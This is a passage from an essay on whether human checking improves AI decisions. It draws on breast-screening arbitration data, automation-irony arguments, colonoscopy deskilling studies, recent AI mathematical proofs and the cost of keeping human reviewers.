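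Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 65.4 per cent of the 723 women with cancer in the final sample and 11.8 per cent of the women without it. After arbitration, these figures fell to 49.2 and 3.2 per cent. Arbitration therefore spared about 3,900 women without cancer a recall, but it also dismissed correct flags for about 117 women with cancer, including 93 whom the AI had flagged.

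The formula in the illustration counts every error equally, so this trade-off would score very well. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many false alarms are worth accepting to diagnose one cancer earlier, which no measure of accuracy can determine.

The arbitrators often had good reason to disagree with the AI. Of the 93 cancers, 80 were found only between screenings or at the next round, three years later. Researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of these, the AI had correctly flagged the woman but marked the wrong place, so a recall might not have found her cancer. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer, so the arbitrators rejected a completely correct reading.

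After arbitration, AI with one reader performed about as well as two human readers, who found 48.0 per cent of the cancers. The first reader and the AI had flagged 32.4 per cent of the cancers that emerged between screenings, but only 8.8 per cent were still flagged after arbitration, so most of the potential for earlier diagnosis was lost. Some of the researchers worked for Google. The arbitrators also knew that no patient's care depended on their decisions, so they might choose differently in a real clinic.

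### Monitoring and loss of skill

People also make the opposite mistake and accept advice they should reject. Sánchez describes experiments in which people read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and another in which a model's errors misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. People who trust the system too much correct fewer of its errors, and people who trust it too little reverse more of its correct answers. Telling users to be more sceptical or more trusting may therefore just replace one kind of mistake with the other.

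The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better machines can make these problems worse. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask them to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare events. They also lose skills they do not practise, and a machine is likely to fail in unusual situations that require more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

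Shneiderman cites Bainbridge among the critics of autonomous machines, and accepts that loss of skill and the difficulty of staying vigilant remain open problems. These problems also apply to the designs he prefers, because a system with high automation and high human control still relies on a person who seldom has to act but must act well when needed.

The Swedish trial shows how monotonous such work can become. In earlier studies of the same software, 87 to 90 per cent of screen-detected cancers were in scans that it scored 10. If the proportion was similar in the trial, radiologists reading the lower-scoring scans found a cancer in about one scan in 1,100 to 1,400, compared with one in 200 under standard reading. The trial's overall results give no sign that radiologists read these scans poorly, but they cannot show how well people would do this work over ten years.

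Someone who checks one case at a time may also miss a gradual decline. Sánchez cites a sepsis prediction model that hospitals were already using when independent researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The staff who used it every day had not noticed the problem, perhaps because each prediction looked plausible by itself.

The most discussed evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out growths on the screen. The study covered only procedures done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the system, and in 22.4 per cent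 of 648 procedures in the three months after.

Reliance on AI is only one possible explanation. The patients in the two periods differed, and Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The doctors were also busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system arrived, and that tired or hurried doctors could miss more.

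A later Norwegian trial found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The figures are the share of procedures in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
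|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly before and after using AI. The margins of error rule out a decline as large as the one in the Polish study, at least for growths of this size. The Polish study also counted smaller adenomas, and doctors' ability to spot those might decline first. The less experienced doctors also had more than a year of extra practice by the end, which could have hidden some loss of skill. However, they did not keep a significant part of the improvement they had shown with AI, so they learned little from the system.

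Neither study fully tests Bainbridge's argument, because the doctors still carried out every procedure themselves while the software highlighted parts of the picture. Someone who only supervises a machine gets much less practice. In the illustration, if the user's skill faded until she corrected a fifth of the errors instead of half, and nothing else changed, she would raise the 80 per cent system to only 80.8 per cent.

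Designers can counter this by giving people real work to do. Radiologists in the Swedish trial kept practising because they read each scan before seeing the system's marks. But such a design saves less time than one in which the person only checks the system's answer.

### The claim of human superiority

In Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman denied that machines acting alone could surpass or take over "any meaningful notion of human intelligence, creativity, and responsibility". He argued that machines lack curiosity and common sense, and that their understanding of causes seemed shallow compared with how people formulate problems, find innovative solutions and challenge existing beliefs. If he were right, a person could always add something to the machine's answer.

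Work on the hardest problems in mathematics has since tested whether human control improves results. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported the same month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

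On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. This decades-old problem asks whether certain transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces must always map some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026), a model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

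Constructing an object that experts had sought for decades is creative by any ordinary standard, so Shneiderman's claim about intelligence and creativity has failed as a prediction about what machines can achieve. He could still defend it by stressing the word "meaningful", since people posed both problems and decided that they mattered, and nothing in the proofs shows that a machine was curious about the answer. But this defence gives no reason to expect a person to improve the machine's proof, and using it to dismiss every such success would make his claim untestable.

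Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check a proof line by line. In medicine, no program can confirm that a hospital chose the right treatment, and the outcome may take years to appear. Human judgement may add more in fields like this, particularly if staff know something about the patient that is not in the records. But designers can no longer assume that it does, so they have to measure its contribution for each task, and again when the system improves.

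### Reasons for control that remain

Shneiderman's other reasons for human control, such as responsibility, do not require people to be better than machines. He argues that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do, because they will be responsible for the result. This is a good argument for giving control to whoever is responsible for a system, but it doesn't show that someone must approve every case.

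In the Swedish trial, people decided which scores called for a second reader and told radiologists when to recall women, and these rules affected every woman in the AI group. A hospital director who can set such rules, inspect the results and stop using the system has considerable control, but a radiologist who can overrule the AI has very little if she has no time to look properly. Making her responsible would only give the hospital someone to blame. The same danger appears in Douer and Meyer's calculations of human influence, where a person can keep full authority over a decision while contributing almost nothing to it.

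Another reason for human control is that people have to live by the values a system applies. The London study leaves open whether sparing 3,900 women a recall is worth missing a chance to diagnose 117 cancers, some of them years earlier. An anxious woman and one who has watched her mother die of breast cancer might answer differently, and neither would be wrong. Even if a machine learned to predict their answers very accurately, they could reasonably want to make the choice themselves, just as voters would object if a reliable forecast replaced the election.

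Self-efficacy, or belief in one's own ability, is a strong reason for people to control their own affairs. Someone who enjoys baking loses nothing she cares about if a machine bakes better bread. The reason is much weaker when other people bear the consequences. A radiologist may feel more capable when she makes the final decision, but that does not justify missing more cancers. The patients' own self-efficacy is also a reason to let them choose between treatments or operate a pain-relief pump themselves.

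Better performance is still a reason for human control wherever people can reliably spot the machine's errors or supply information it lacks. Unlike the reasons based on responsibility, values and self-efficacy, this one can stop applying when a new model is released.

### Paying for people who add little

The illustration also shows why employers will want to remove human checkers. As the system improves, each extra correct answer gained by checking costs more, even if the checker's wages and skill stay the same. Suppose each check costs €5, or €500 for 100 answers. With the 80 per cent system, checking adds 6.8 correct answers at about €74 each. With the 90 per cent system, it adds only 1.4, at about €357 each. With the 95 per cent system, the employer pays €500 and gets fewer correct answers than without checking.

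Breast screening is already under pressure. Britain has 30 per cent fewer radiologists than it needs, and Warren and colleagues cite a forecast that the shortage will reach 40 per cent by 2028. They estimate that replacing the second reader with AI would save about 40 per cent of reading time, even if each arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes double reading as a growing strain in Norway for similar reasons. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* includes a programme in which AI reads the scan without a radiologist.

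It can be worth keeping the radiologists who read low-scoring scans, even though they find cancers so rarely that they are the obvious people to remove next. At an invented price of €5 a reading, each cancer they find would cost between €5,500 and €7,000, before the cost of any false alarms, and a health service might be willing to pay that. Whether oversight is worth its cost depends on how much harm an error does as well as how often the person catches one.

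An organisation that saves wages by removing human reviewers often does not suffer the resulting harm. If a company stops checking its hiring software's decisions, it saves money at once, while good candidates whom the software wrongly rejects may never find out. The company may therefore remove reviewers long before they stop being useful. Legal liability and the insurance that Shneiderman recommends would make it pay for more of the errors, which would give it a stronger reason to keep the reviewers.

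When checking every case is no longer worthwhile, people can still check the system's overall performance, but a small random sample may not be enough. Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and radiologists read 5 per cent of the 90,000 low-scoring scans. They would probably find only three or four cancers, too few to tell whether the AI had begun to miss more. The hospital would learn more by tracking every cancer that appears between screenings, as the Swedish researchers did. If the number rose, it could have radiologists read the low-scoring scans again, provided it still had radiologists who knew how to read them.
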